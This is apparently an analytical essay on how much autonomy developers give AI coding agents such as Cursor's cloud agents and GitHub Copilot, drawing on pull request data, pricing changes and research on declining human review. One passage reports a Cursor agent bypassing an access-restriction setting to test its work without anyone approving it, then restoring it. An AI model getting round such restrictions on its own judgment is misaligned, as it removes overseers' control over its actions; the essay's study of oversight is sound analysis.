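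Truell credits better models, which could keep track of more information and carry out longer sequences of actions. He says habits changed slowly through the summer of 2025 and then rapidly over "the last few months", with the releases of Claude Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Cursor's own Composer 1.5. The first two came out in February 2026, the month he was writing, so they can explain only the last few weeks of the change. Better models in general are still a plausible cause, because most of the shift came well after the new default, as we would expect if people kept using the agent only once it was good enough.

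Users also had to pay for heavy agent use, so free computing is less likely to explain the growth. Sacra's *Cursor shifts to usage based pricing* describes how flat plans worked for autocomplete and short chats but gave way to usage-based charges as agents took on longer jobs.

Truell says the ordinary Cursor agent keeps the developer "in the loop at every step", so someone could switch to it from Tab without giving up much supervision, but switching to cloud agents requires giving up more.

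### From a request to a pull request

On 24 February 2026, Cursor launched a new version of its cloud agents, which Nelle and Robbins describe in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*. Developers can start an agent from a browser, a phone, the Cursor app, GitHub or the workplace chat program Slack. Each agent gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data center, with a copy of the code. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, the machine also has a full desktop and a browser, so the agent can use the software it is changing.

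Suppose the developer at the online shop sends the agent the bug report about double shipping charges. The agent corrects the shipping function, starts a test copy of the shop, places an order in the browser and checks the total. If the total is still wrong, it tries again. It then opens a pull request with logs, screenshots and a video of the test order. The developer can watch the video, read the changed code, or take over the agent's desktop and place an order herself before deciding whether to merge.

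Nelle and Robbins describe a real case in which Cursor's staff asked an agent to add links to source code on the pages of Cursor's plugin marketplace. The agent added the links, recorded itself clicking them and resolved conflicts with other changes to the code. To test its work, it bypassed a setting that restricted access to the marketplace page, then restored the setting before handing over the code. The bypass was harmless because the agent was working on an isolated machine, and nobody had to approve it.

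In *What we've learned building cloud agents*, Ma explains that Cursor's instructions encourage cloud agents to be more autonomous than local ones, because a cloud agent waiting for permission might sit idle for hours. This puts Gwern's argument about human delay into practice. Cursor also used to have its software check the agent's work after every task, but handed more of the process to the agent as models improved.

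Over the same period, Cursor loosened control over individual steps while strengthening the sandbox, as OpenAI did with Codex. Hogan and Saripalli's *How we set up our cloud agent environment* lists restrictions on network and code repository access, along with a filter that hides passwords and keys from the agent.

It is less clear how closely people check the result. Truell says cloud agents return logs, videos and live previews "rather than diffs", the line-by-line lists of changes that developers traditionally review. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* more cautiously says that users can validate the work before they turn to the diff. Developers who skip the diff could miss problems, because a video of one correct order wouldn't show that overseas customers still pay twice, or that the fix introduced a security weakness. The agent also chooses what to record. A developer who relies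 on the video can still reject the change, but she has less information to base that decision on.

Some developers move agents to the cloud for reasons unrelated to supervision. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, reports that the developer Peter Steinberger built a cloud system because running several agents on his own machine was overheating the processor and slowing everything down.

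### Cursor's own pull requests

Cloud agents made about 10% of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its main codebase in December 2025. Their share of the company's merged pull requests was 35% in late February 2026 and more than 40% by June. Hogan and Saripalli later put it at "more than half". That is safer to cite than the 56% in Daily News' *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud Agents*, which is a short digest of a company announcement.

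This is weak evidence about customers. Cursor's engineers build the product, have reason to test it on their own work, and benefit from publishing a high number. They also rebuilt their development environment for the agents and added a tool that lets an agent start every part of Cursor's software with simple commands. Truell concedes that much remains to be done before other companies can work this way, because a faulty test that one developer can get around will interrupt every agent's run.

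The percentage also counts a one-line fix the same as a major feature. Cursor runs agents that look for untested code each morning and others that triage bug reports, according to Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (2026). This routine work could produce many small pull requests. Another agent rates the risk of each pull request, approves the low-risk ones automatically and assigns human reviewers to the rest, so some pull requests may be merged without a person checking them.

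Other developers are also using agents more. The share of GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese report on GitHub's annual survey. But that count includes agents that don't run in the cloud, so Cursor's staff probably rely on cloud agents much more than most developers do.

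In September 2026, Cursor released Projects, in which a coordinator agent plans a large job and directs many other agents. Lindh says in *Introducing Projects* that Cursor staff who work mainly this way merge six times as many pull requests. By comparison, a University of Chicago study reported by Fortune (2025) found a 39% increase for customers' teams that used Cursor. Much of the sixfold difference may come from who chose to use Projects and from jobs that naturally split into hundreds of small changes.

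According to Lindh, a developer running a long migration first agrees on a safe approach with the coordinator and reviews each pull request closely, then reviews less as the fixes hold up. One Cursor engineer who used to review every fix to the company's visual design now checks only where the work needs attention. These developers give up control over results as the agent proves reliable, which fits the output reading better than the bounded one. Cursor wants to go further, toward what Nelle and Robbins call "self-driving codebases", where agents merge code, manage its release and monitor the live product.

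Cursor's public users may also be reviewing code less. Amplifying found that someone other than the author had reviewed 60% of a sample of 120 merged Cursor pull requests from May and June 2026, but only 35.8% of another 120 merged around August. In projects owned by organizations or with at least ten stars, the share fell only from 87.5% to 77.8%. The samples are small, and a developer working alone may read her agent's code carefully without leaving a review on GitHub.

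### Heavy users and parallel agents

In Cursor's customer data, a small group accounts for most use of agents. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks, so the average user in that group used about 17 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

Cursor charges heavy users for extra usage, so much of its revenue may come from them. As with Claude Code, that revenue may reflect a small group's demand for autonomy more than what most customers want.

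Tokens are only a rough guide to revenue, though. In tests cited by Amplifying, Cursor's agent used about 1.4 million tokens per task with the company's own Composer 2.5 model, which cost $0.07 at standard prices, and 1.5 million with Claude Opus 4.7, which cost $1.47. Tokens are an even rougher guide to delegation. About 90% of Cursor's token use is input, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, so most of it goes to reading existing code and documents.

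Running several agents at once is better evidence that someone has stopped supervising each step. Among the most engaged users, apparently the top 1%, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, and 40.4% did so while at least two others were running. Among users between the median and the 90th percentile, the figures were 25.2% and 3.1%.

This comparison is partly circular, because running several agents uses more tokens and so helps put a person in the top group. Heavy users also start more chats, so their chats have more chances to overlap. Still, most customers evidently don't run several agents at once. About three-quarters of the users in the middle group never ran two agents at the same time in four weeks, even though they were more active than half of Cursor's users.

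Developers who run several cloud agents at once may still be practicing bounded delegation. A developer with four agents can't watch them all, but each can work in its own sandbox and return its own pull request. She may also be getting less useful work from them than the volume of output suggests. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike, a customer of Cursor's cloud agents, warns that the agents make it easy to do a lot at once but can also let wasteful work go unnoticed.

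Hollick suggests that today's heaviest users may show how others will work later. So far, business AI use shows little sign of agents that run around the clock. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites an analysis by economists at Ramp, a corporate card company, which found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions, whereas use spread evenly across the week would put about 14% on Sunday.

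The economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The claim that employees start most of it is well supported, but it doesn't follow that they supervise it, because an employee can start an agent on a weekday and never look at what it does. Agents that respond automatically to bug reports or new pull requests would also be busiest on weekdays, when people write them.

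### Do cloud agents need repeated direction?

Cursor also published figures on cloud-agent conversations that people started in June 2026. About a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four-fifths of those with 12 or more turns. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. About 22% of one-turn conversations and at least 47% of the long ones therefore ended in merged code.

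Longer conversations could be linked to success even if the additional direction had no effect on how well the agent did. They may have been the more serious tasks. Some one-turn requests were probably never meant to produce code. For example, Nelle and Robbins describe asking one agent to explain a security weakness and another to spend 45 minutes testing Cursor's documentation site. Developers may also abandon a hopeless attempt after one turn and continue with a promising one. Some of the turns may have come after the pull request, when the developer asked for corrections.

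The figures also don't show that long conversations use a developer's time efficiently. If she sends one message per turn, 12 separate one-turn requests would yield about 2.7 merged pull requests, while one 12-turn conversation would yield about 0.5. The long conversation is the better choice only if its result is worth considerably more.

The objection about serious tasks is weaker against a more modest conclusion. If people stay involved for a dozen turns when the work matters, cloud agents aren't replacing human direction on that work, whatever the reason for the extra turns. How common this is depends on the share of conversations that run that long. If 90% of conversations had one turn and 10% had at least 12, roughly four-fifths of the merged pull requests would still come from the single-turn conversations.

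The content of the later messages would help distinguish the readings. A developer who writes "that's still wrong" is correcting the agent's mistakes, and would presumably write less to a better agent. But a more reliable agent wouldn't necessarily reduce messages like "now that I've seen it, do it differently," where the developer is deciding what she wants.

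## GitHub Copilot's agent and human review of pull requests

GitHub designed Copilot's cloud agent to write and propose code but not to merge it, so a person has to act before the code becomes part of the project. Cursor, by contrast, lets its customers decide how closely to check a cloud agent's work. Of the four main products, Copilot's agent is the closest to a test of whether compulsory review drives buyers away.

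### From a bug report to a draft pull request

On GitHub, an "issue" is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The developer at the online shop can assign the shipping bug to Copilot much as she would to a colleague. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot adds an eyes emoji to the issue and soon afterwards opens a draft pull request linked to it.

The agent edits the code and runs the tests on a temporary machine, which GitHub deletes after the session, according to GitHub's *Application card*. By default, it also scans its changes for security weaknesses and stray passwords, checks new packages against a database of known threats, and requests feedback from Copilot code review, a separate AI tool that comments on pull requests. Then it asks the developer for a review. If she comments that overseas customers still pay twice, the agent revises the code and updates the pull request.

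GitHub restricts the agent in several other ways. Only people who can change the project's code can give it work, and it can push changes to only one branch. Customers can relax some of the limits but not others:

| Limit | Default | What customers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Approved addresses only, mainly for downloading packages | They can approve more addresses or turn the firewall off |
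| Automated workflows | A person must approve each run | Since March 2026, administrators can let them run at once |
| Security and quality checks | On | Administrators can turn them off |
| Approving its own work | Not allowed | No setting for the agent, but Copilot code review can now approve pull requests |

The rule on workflows probably causes the most delay. Workflows are jobs that GitHub runs when code changes, such as a project's official tests, and they may have access to passwords and keys. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so someone has to click a button before they run. GitHub conceded in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that this "slows down the feedback loop" and let administrators drop the requirement. GitHub warns administrators in its documentation that unreviewed code could then access the project's secrets or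 gain permission to change the project's code. GitHub also lets customers turn off the optional checks to make Copilot faster.

GitHub has also begun to let AI do some of the reviewing. On 27 August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full automatic reviews to pull requests by Copilot's cloud agent. Five days later, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that the review tool could give approvals that count toward the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The online shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages and keep human approval for the payment code. The announcement doesn't exclude pull requests by the cloud agent, so Copilot's review tool may now be able to approve code that the cloud agent wrote.

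At least one change, however, allowed stricter review. In August, GitHub let administrators require an additional approval for Copilot's pull requests when someone had started the work from a Microsoft Teams chat, according to *GitHub: Dritte Freigabe für Copilot-PRs aus Teams*, a report in the German Digital Magazin.

### How much review is compulsory?

GitHub can require a person to merge the agent's pull request, but it can't ensure that the person reads the code. If the project doesn't require approvals, the developer who requested the work can merge it after a glance. If it does, someone else has to review the pull request, because GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the requesting developer's approval doesn't count.

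Human approval may also become less of an obstacle to merging. In June 2026 GitHub previewed Agent Merge, a feature of its new desktop app that follows a pull request, repairs failing checks and waits until the project's conditions for merging are met. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) reports that developers choose which steps Copilot may take, and that these can include merging. A developer who allows this consents to the merge before the work is finished.

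Copilot customers can also avoid the cloud agent by using "agent mode", a separate Copilot product in code editors such as VS Code. Agent mode changes files on the developer's own computer while she works, and she saves the result under her own name, with or without a pull request. The cloud agent, which GitHub (2025) calls an "asynchronous, autonomous background agent", finishes by requesting a review. Agent mode has its own controls, but users can loosen those too. In April 2026 GitHub added a global auto-approve setting to its plug-in for JetBrains editors, according to *GitHub Copilot Latest Updates*, an unofficial copy of the company's product news.

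A subscriber who dislikes the cloud agent's rules can switch to agent mode without leaving GitHub, and the switch won't change GitHub's subscriber count.

### Did the rules cost GitHub buyers?

Public use of the cloud agent fell in 2026. Amplifying counted about 45,000 pull requests a week from the agent in December 2025 and 43,000 in early May. Amplifying's *GitHub Copilot* reports 115,560 between 10 August and 4 October, or about 14,400 a week. Claude Code, which lets users switch off its limits on merging, grew enormously over the same period.

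The count of 170 for a week in late November is almost certainly wrong. The agent made 19,535 signed commits in the week ending 18 October, and nearly all of its users are unlikely to have left within about five weeks. Jules's count collapsed in the same weeks, which also suggests an error. Amplifying probably wrote its defense of the decline before the agent's count collapsed, since it refers to a "halving".

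GitHub has been changing how it credits the agent's work. In June, its *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) announced that searches for a person's pull requests would include those Copilot had opened for them. In July, the change reached the data feeds that outside researchers use, and GitHub said similar changes would follow. The July change can't have caused the collapse alone, because Amplifying kept finding Copilot's pull requests until October, but a later one might have. Robbes and colleagues had warned that methods of detecting agents would need frequent updates because the products change quickly.

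The fall of about two-thirds between May and early autumn may well be real, but compulsory review is only one possible cause. In April, GitHub (2026) let users of its mobile app have the agent work on a branch without immediately opening a pull request, so some work may no longer appear in the count. GitHub also paused some new sign-ups for Copilot's business plan that month, according to its *View and manage agent sessions from issues and projects*. The count has also never included private projects, where most corporate customers presumably use the agent.

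Rival products may simply have been better. Scott Gainous, an engineering executive at the hiring-software company Hireology, said in TechTarget's *GitHub Agent HQ opens platform to third-party coding agents* that his team had paused Copilot because Claude Code and Anthropic's Sonnet models did so well on benchmarks, and he didn't mention review. GitHub also seems to think quality and price matter a great deal. It launched Copilot Fusion, which chooses among AI models for each task, with the claim that it scored within two points of Claude Code on coding at about half the cost, according to Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*.

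GitHub relaxed some of the rules, which is the best sign that they had drawbacks. The company said it made workflow approval optional because the delay was a nuisance in some projects. This is evidence of demand for faster checks, but a team that lets tests run automatically may still read every change before merging it.

### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would hold the model, the price and the type of work constant and change only the review rule. GitHub is unusually well placed to run one. Since February 2026, some subscribers have been able to use Claude and Codex inside GitHub, with its review process, as Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* (2026) describes. Suppose a company pays for its developers to use the same Claude model both there and in Claude Code. If they take similar bugs to Claude Code whenever they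 can, something about GitHub's process is putting them off, though it could be a slower machine or an awkward menu rather than the review.

An experiment that let the agent merge its own work in randomly chosen projects, and measured whether developers on those projects used it more, would remove that problem. It would be risky, and few companies would allow it on code that handles payments.

GitHub could provide useful evidence without an experiment by publishing the share of projects whose administrators let Copilot approve pull requests, and for which files. The setting is off by default, so turning it on is a choice. If demand for autonomy is open-ended, many administrators would turn it on for all files. If they mostly allowed it for documentation and still required human approval for sensitive code, that would fit bounded demand better, although someone who cares only about output might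 set the same limits.

### How often people review agents' work

Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests that developers merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026. All were in what it calls significant projects, which belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The other 56% had no such review, although Amplifying says in its summary that most merged agent work "still passes a human".

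Review rates differed a lot between agents. Most of the merged work by Codex and by Devin, a cloud agent from Cognition, had no second reviewer. Amplifying says people reviewed nearly all of the work by Copilot's agent, but its page on Copilot gives a rate of 80.5% for significant projects and 64.2% for all the Copilot pull requests it sampled, including those in small personal projects.

These samples are small. With 268 independent cases, the 44% could plausibly be between 38% and 50%, and that range would be wider if many cases came from the same few projects. If six agents split the sample evenly, each would have about 45 pull requests, so an 80% rate for one agent could easily be off by 12 points either way.

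Missing reviews are also hard to interpret. As with Cursor, a developer may read every changed line in her editor and merge the work without leaving a review on GitHub.

Part of the gap between agents may come from whose name is on the pull request. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so a review by the developer who asked for the fix counts as a review by someone other than the author. Codex's work often appears under the developer's own name, so her reading of it doesn't count as a review. This can't be the whole explanation, because Devin also has its own account.

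Cursor doesn't require people to review its agent's work in the way GitHub does, yet Amplifying found a human reviewer for 77.8% of Cursor's merged pull requests in significant projects around August, close to Copilot's 80.5%. Established projects may apply their own review habits and rules whichever agent did the work, in which case the customer's rules matter more than the vendor's.

More seriously, Amplifying's figures for Copilot contradict each other. In its much larger weekly count, only 4.2% of the agent's merged pull requests had any GitHub review before merging, even including reviews by bots. Chance can't explain the gap between that figure and the 64.2% from a sample of 120. Either the sample is very unusual or the weekly count misses most reviews. Until that is resolved, the safest conclusion is that a lot of agent code is merged without a recorded human review, but the exact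 share is unknown.

Human review slows merging. In the sample, Copilot pull requests with a human reviewer took a median of about 74 minutes to merge, compared with 12 minutes for the others. Reviewed changes may have been larger or riskier, and most of the extra hour was probably spent waiting for a colleague rather than reading. A fast merge doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because 12 minutes is long enough to read a small fix.

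### Do agents' pull requests get accepted?

Most academic research on this question uses one dataset. Li and colleagues collected 932,791 pull requests that five agents made in 116,211 projects, and described them in *AIDev* (2026). Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars. About 65% of these are from Codex and only 459 are from Claude Code, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

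The papers that use AIDev came out in 2026, but the pull requests are mostly from 2025, when the agents were new. Copilot's begin in May 2025 and cover 11 weeks. The papers can't confirm each other the way independent studies would, because they analyze the same data.

Small differences in method produce very different acceptance rates. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that projects accepted 45% of Copilot's pull requests and 83% of Codex's. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), the rate for Copilot is 68%, but that study excluded pull requests that were still open or that no one other than the creator had commented on or reviewed.

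Copilot's lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean its code was worse. Copilot opens a draft pull request at the start, so its failures are public. If a developer sees an agent's changes first and opens a pull request only when she likes them, the failures aren't in the data. Amplifying points out that a high merge rate can also mean people merge their own agents' work without asking anyone else.

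Comparing agents' pull requests with ones the same people wrote themselves avoids some of these problems. Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code and found that projects merged its pull requests less often than the developers' own, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Li and colleagues had earlier compared agents with people within popular projects and also found lower acceptance for agents. Even the comparison by Watanabe and colleagues is imperfect, because developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they keep.

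Newer figures are higher, at least for Claude Code. Amplifying reports merge rates for recent pull requests in 2026 of 91.1% for Claude Code, 84.7% for Codex and about 68% for Copilot. These rates cover all kinds of public projects, and there seems to be no human baseline, so they can't show whether agents have caught up with people.

It is also unclear how much people correct agents' work before merging it. Over eight weeks in late summer 2026, Copilot's pull requests averaged 1.6 commits each, which suggests that most didn't go through several rounds of revision. But this average counts only the agent's commits, so it misses changes developers made by hand.

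In 2025, people often rejected agents' work. Of the 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in the AIDev subset, projects had closed 1,497 (46%) without merging them, according to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026). Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission prompts, but a whole fix, like a plan, gives a reviewer more to object to than a single command does.

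People were also closely involved in the larger projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that only 11% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars had no human comment, though some of the comments will have been instructions to the agent rather than reviews. However, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that He and colleagues found automated review had overtaken human review in projects that adopted agents. This would follow from Gwern's argument once agents produce more code than people can read, but a project can use automated review as a first filter and still leave the decision to a person.

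The reasons for rejection help show why people value review. Ehsani and colleagues read rejected agent pull requests and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the code didn't build or pass its tests. Larger changes were also less likely to be merged. Better agents would produce fewer broken builds, so reviewers who were mainly guarding against those would have less reason to keep checking, as expected under the output reading. Abandonment is a different problem, because a more capable agent that opened more pull requests would leave reviewers even less time for each.

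## A company that asked its developers to double their output

If buyers care only about output, they should cut human review where it delays delivery and keep it where it prevents rework. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in almost exactly this position. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineering staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, an instruction the paper calls the "2x mandate". The company measured progress in merged pull requests per engineer per month.

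The company, which He and colleagues don't name, sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. It is young and keen on AI, and it pays for coding tools with no spending limit per developer. Its staff mostly used Cursor at first and Claude Code later. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, so some of the 802 had probably left before the mandate or joined after it.

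### Did output really double?

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Staff changes can't explain the increase, because output rose 2.3-fold among the 246 developers active throughout. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after their first use of Cursor or Claude Code. Developers started at different times, and 113 of the 564 with enough data never started, which helps separate the tools' effect from company-wide trends. At the level of use reached by April 2026, developers opened an estimated 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI.

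That estimate is less certain than the doubling itself, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and the early adopters were already more productive. Two stricter methods estimate the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. He et al. argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Even so, tracking the same developers over time gives better evidence than Anthropic's 25% difference in pull requests for auto mode users, who may already have been more productive.

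The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the pull request target. The extra lines may not all be useful, because AI can write wordier code than people do. Developers also worked a little more. They were active on about 15 days a month instead of 14, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

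He and colleagues describe the results as an "upper envelope" rather than an industry average because few companies offer such favorable conditions. Even at this company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, so a bank with decades-old software shouldn't expect its output to double.

### Twice the changes, half the attention

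Suppose the online shop has ten developers who each open 20 pull requests a month and spend 20 hours reviewing one another's work. Together they have 200 hours for 200 pull requests, or an hour for each. If output doubles and reviewing time stays the same, each pull request gets 30 minutes. If the typical pull request also grows from 35 to 61 lines, review time per line falls from about 103 seconds to 30.

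The shop could keep the full hour by having everyone review for 40 hours a month, roughly a quarter of their working time, but that would use up much of the time the agents had saved. Otherwise it has four main options:

- **Review less.** Developers read the risky changes closely and merge the others after a glance or unread.
- **Automate review.** An AI tool reads every change, and people look only at some of them.
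- **Make changes smaller.** Each one is easier to understand, but this saves little time if the total amount of code stays the same.
- **Cap output.** The shop limits how many changes agents can open, which protects review but gives up some of the extra output.

The company did not cap output, and its code changes became larger. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company handled the extra work partly with more human review but mainly with automated review.

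| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests with a human reviewer grew, even though their share fell. Before the increase, 89 of every 100 pull requests had a human reviewer. If that was also true in early 2025, then as every 100 pull requests became 310 by April 2026, the number with a human reviewer rose from 89 to about 211, and the number without one rose from 11 to about 99.

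Pull requests that reviewers commented on didn't get finished faster. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, and at least 73 hours in 2026. The company kept pace by closely reviewing a smaller share of its changes, and late in the study it began to let AI approve some changes.

People were about as likely to review an AI-written change as a similar human-written change from the same developer in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a lower review rate for AI pull requests in public AI projects, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

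The share of pull requests that developers merged barely changed, as did the share they later undid, or reverted. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it doesn't show that the unread code was sound, because a security weakness or a badly organized function can survive for years without anyone reverting it. With three times as many changes, a flat revert rate also means about three times as many reverts. Since the company deploys every merged change automatically, customers may encounter the mistakes before anyone undoes them.

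The company's choices fit the output reading better than the bounded one. An employer that valued human review for its own sake could have accepted slower growth, and this one didn't. It also kept checking changes, which the open-ended reading would not predict. However, its target counted merged changes and gave no credit for careful review, so these choices may reflect the target more than what its managers or developers wanted.

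The data also don't capture some human control. As in the public GitHub data, a developer's own reading of her agent's code usually doesn't count as a review. She may also have corrected the agent's plan before it wrote anything. The clear decline was in the share of changes that a second person examined.

### More code, but few more releases

At that company, merging a change releases it to customers. In many other projects, people still have to test and package the software and decide when to release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined how much of the additional code is released. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use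 AI were probably using it privately.

Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding cloud agents brought it to 180%. In total, pull requests rose by about 150%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because the 30% excludes cloud agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for cloud agents, because the agents can't release software directly. For autocomplete and supervised agents alone, commits rose 140%, which is still far more than the 30% increase in releases.

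Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as reviewing and testing. How much an increase in code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25. At zero, more code would be useless without more human work, while at one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of it. If human work stays fixed, the model gives a ceiling on the next stage's output, as a multiple of its earlier level:

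ceiling = (1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%. With σ at 0.25, the exponent is −1/3. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. Amdahl's law puts a similar limit on speed in Gwern's argument, where the constraint is human delay rather than scarce human work.

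The researchers infer the human bottleneck from how the gains shrink; they didn't time anyone's reviews. Other explanations are possible. A team may put three times as many changes into each release without releasing more often. Some developers may also have run short of customers. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not.

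If review is the bottleneck, Gwern's argument applies to review too, and buyers who want more output may come to want software to approve more of the work, even if they don't care about autonomy. Ordinary deadlines would then put pressure on Drexler's division between tactical and strategic decisions.

### Gains from older and newer agents

Earlier research found smaller gains. The University of Chicago study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar found a 39% increase in merged pull requests at companies after Cursor's agent became the default mode, according to Cursor. Sarkar compared 24 organizations that used Cursor with a comparison group of eight, and found that the rates at which developers reverted or fixed code did not worsen, LeadDev reported in November 2025. Studying a change of default has the advantage of including cautious developers as well as enthusiastic ones. But eight organizations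 is a small comparison group, and the agents have improved since.

In METR's 2025 randomized trial, by contrast, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest and isn't evidence against the gains of 2026. It does suggest that some developers adopted agents before the agents saved them time, perhaps because they expected gains they weren't yet getting.

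More recent research suggests that people use agents more when the models improve. Demirer and colleagues cite a finding by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi that weekly messages to Cursor's agent rose 44% after new models came out in late 2025, with the increase concentrated in complex tasks. In Demirer and colleagues' own data, the effect of Claude Code on early adopters' commits also rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The study by He and colleagues instead emphasizes how much each developer had already used AI, though it couldn't separate this from the effect of new models. If better models are the main cause, developers were handing more work to agents because the agents had become more useful, as the output reading predicts.

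### What happened when long runs stopped being free

Until June 2026, Copilot's pricing hid much of the cost of long agent runs. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost a user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the growing cost. Use grew so quickly that GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its individual plans, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026). This is good evidence that people wanted agents at a subsidized price, but weak evidence of what they would pay for without the subsidy.

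On 1 June 2026 GitHub began charging Copilot customers for the tokens they use. Subscription prices stayed the same, but each plan now includes a fixed monthly credit, such as $10 for individuals on the Pro plan and $19 per user for businesses. Customers who run out now have to buy more credit or stop, whereas before they could carry on with a cheaper model.

In the tests of Cursor's agent cited earlier, a task with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $1.47. At that price, $19 a month would cover about 13 tasks. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, the developers were opening 44 pull requests a month.

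Autocomplete uses no credit, so the new billing raises the price of agents relative to autocomplete. If developers mainly liked agents because long runs were free, many should go back to autocomplete or give agents shorter jobs, but if agents are worth their cost, most agent use should continue.

Employers can now set budgets for the whole company, a department or a single user. When the credit runs out, they can pay for more or cut off use. GitHub offered these controls before the change took effect, so they reflect what it expected customers to need rather than how customers responded. There seem to be no public figures on how many employers set caps or how agent use changed after June.

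The first months would be hard to interpret in any case. GitHub raised the standard business credit allowance for existing customers from $19 to $30 per user until the end of August, and individual subscribers with annual plans kept the old billing until their plans expired. Figures from September onward would be more informative.

The company's spending provides some evidence of demand at a real price. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI accounted for all 23 additional pull requests per developer a month, each cost about $37. If AI raised output only 1.46-fold, as in the more cautious estimate, it accounted for about 14 of the 44 pull requests a month, at about $61 each. Either amount is small compared with an engineer's pay, so an employer that wanted more output had little reason to cut back.

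However, the developers didn't pay that bill and had no spending cap, so a long run cost them nothing extra, just as under a flat subscription. The spending shows that their employer was willing to pay for the way they worked, but not that every run was worth its cost.

Usage-based billing also applies to automated oversight. Copilot's code review now uses credit and paid computing time on GitHub's machines, while human review takes staff time. A company with a fixed Copilot budget therefore has to choose between more agent work and more automated checks. If it gave up agent work to keep the checks, even on projects where they rarely caught a mistake, that would be evidence that it valued control and not just output.

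## What developers say they need before granting more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked 203 current users of coding agents how much autonomy they grant, how they check agents' work and what would make them grant more. They wanted to find out what developers would choose if the controls were better, because merged code and spending only show what people did with the agents available to them.

### Who answered the survey

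Wu and colleagues recruited people in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn posts and referrals. They then used Prolific, a paid study platform, to reach developers outside North America. Participants could receive $6, which may have attracted some of the invalid submissions. Of 583 submissions, the researchers removed 122 that were incomplete, were duplicates, failed attention checks or had similar problems. Five of these came from respondents who identified themselves as bots. The researchers removed another 251 from the LinkedIn group because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, about half the time pilot testers took. They removed seven more after a manual check.

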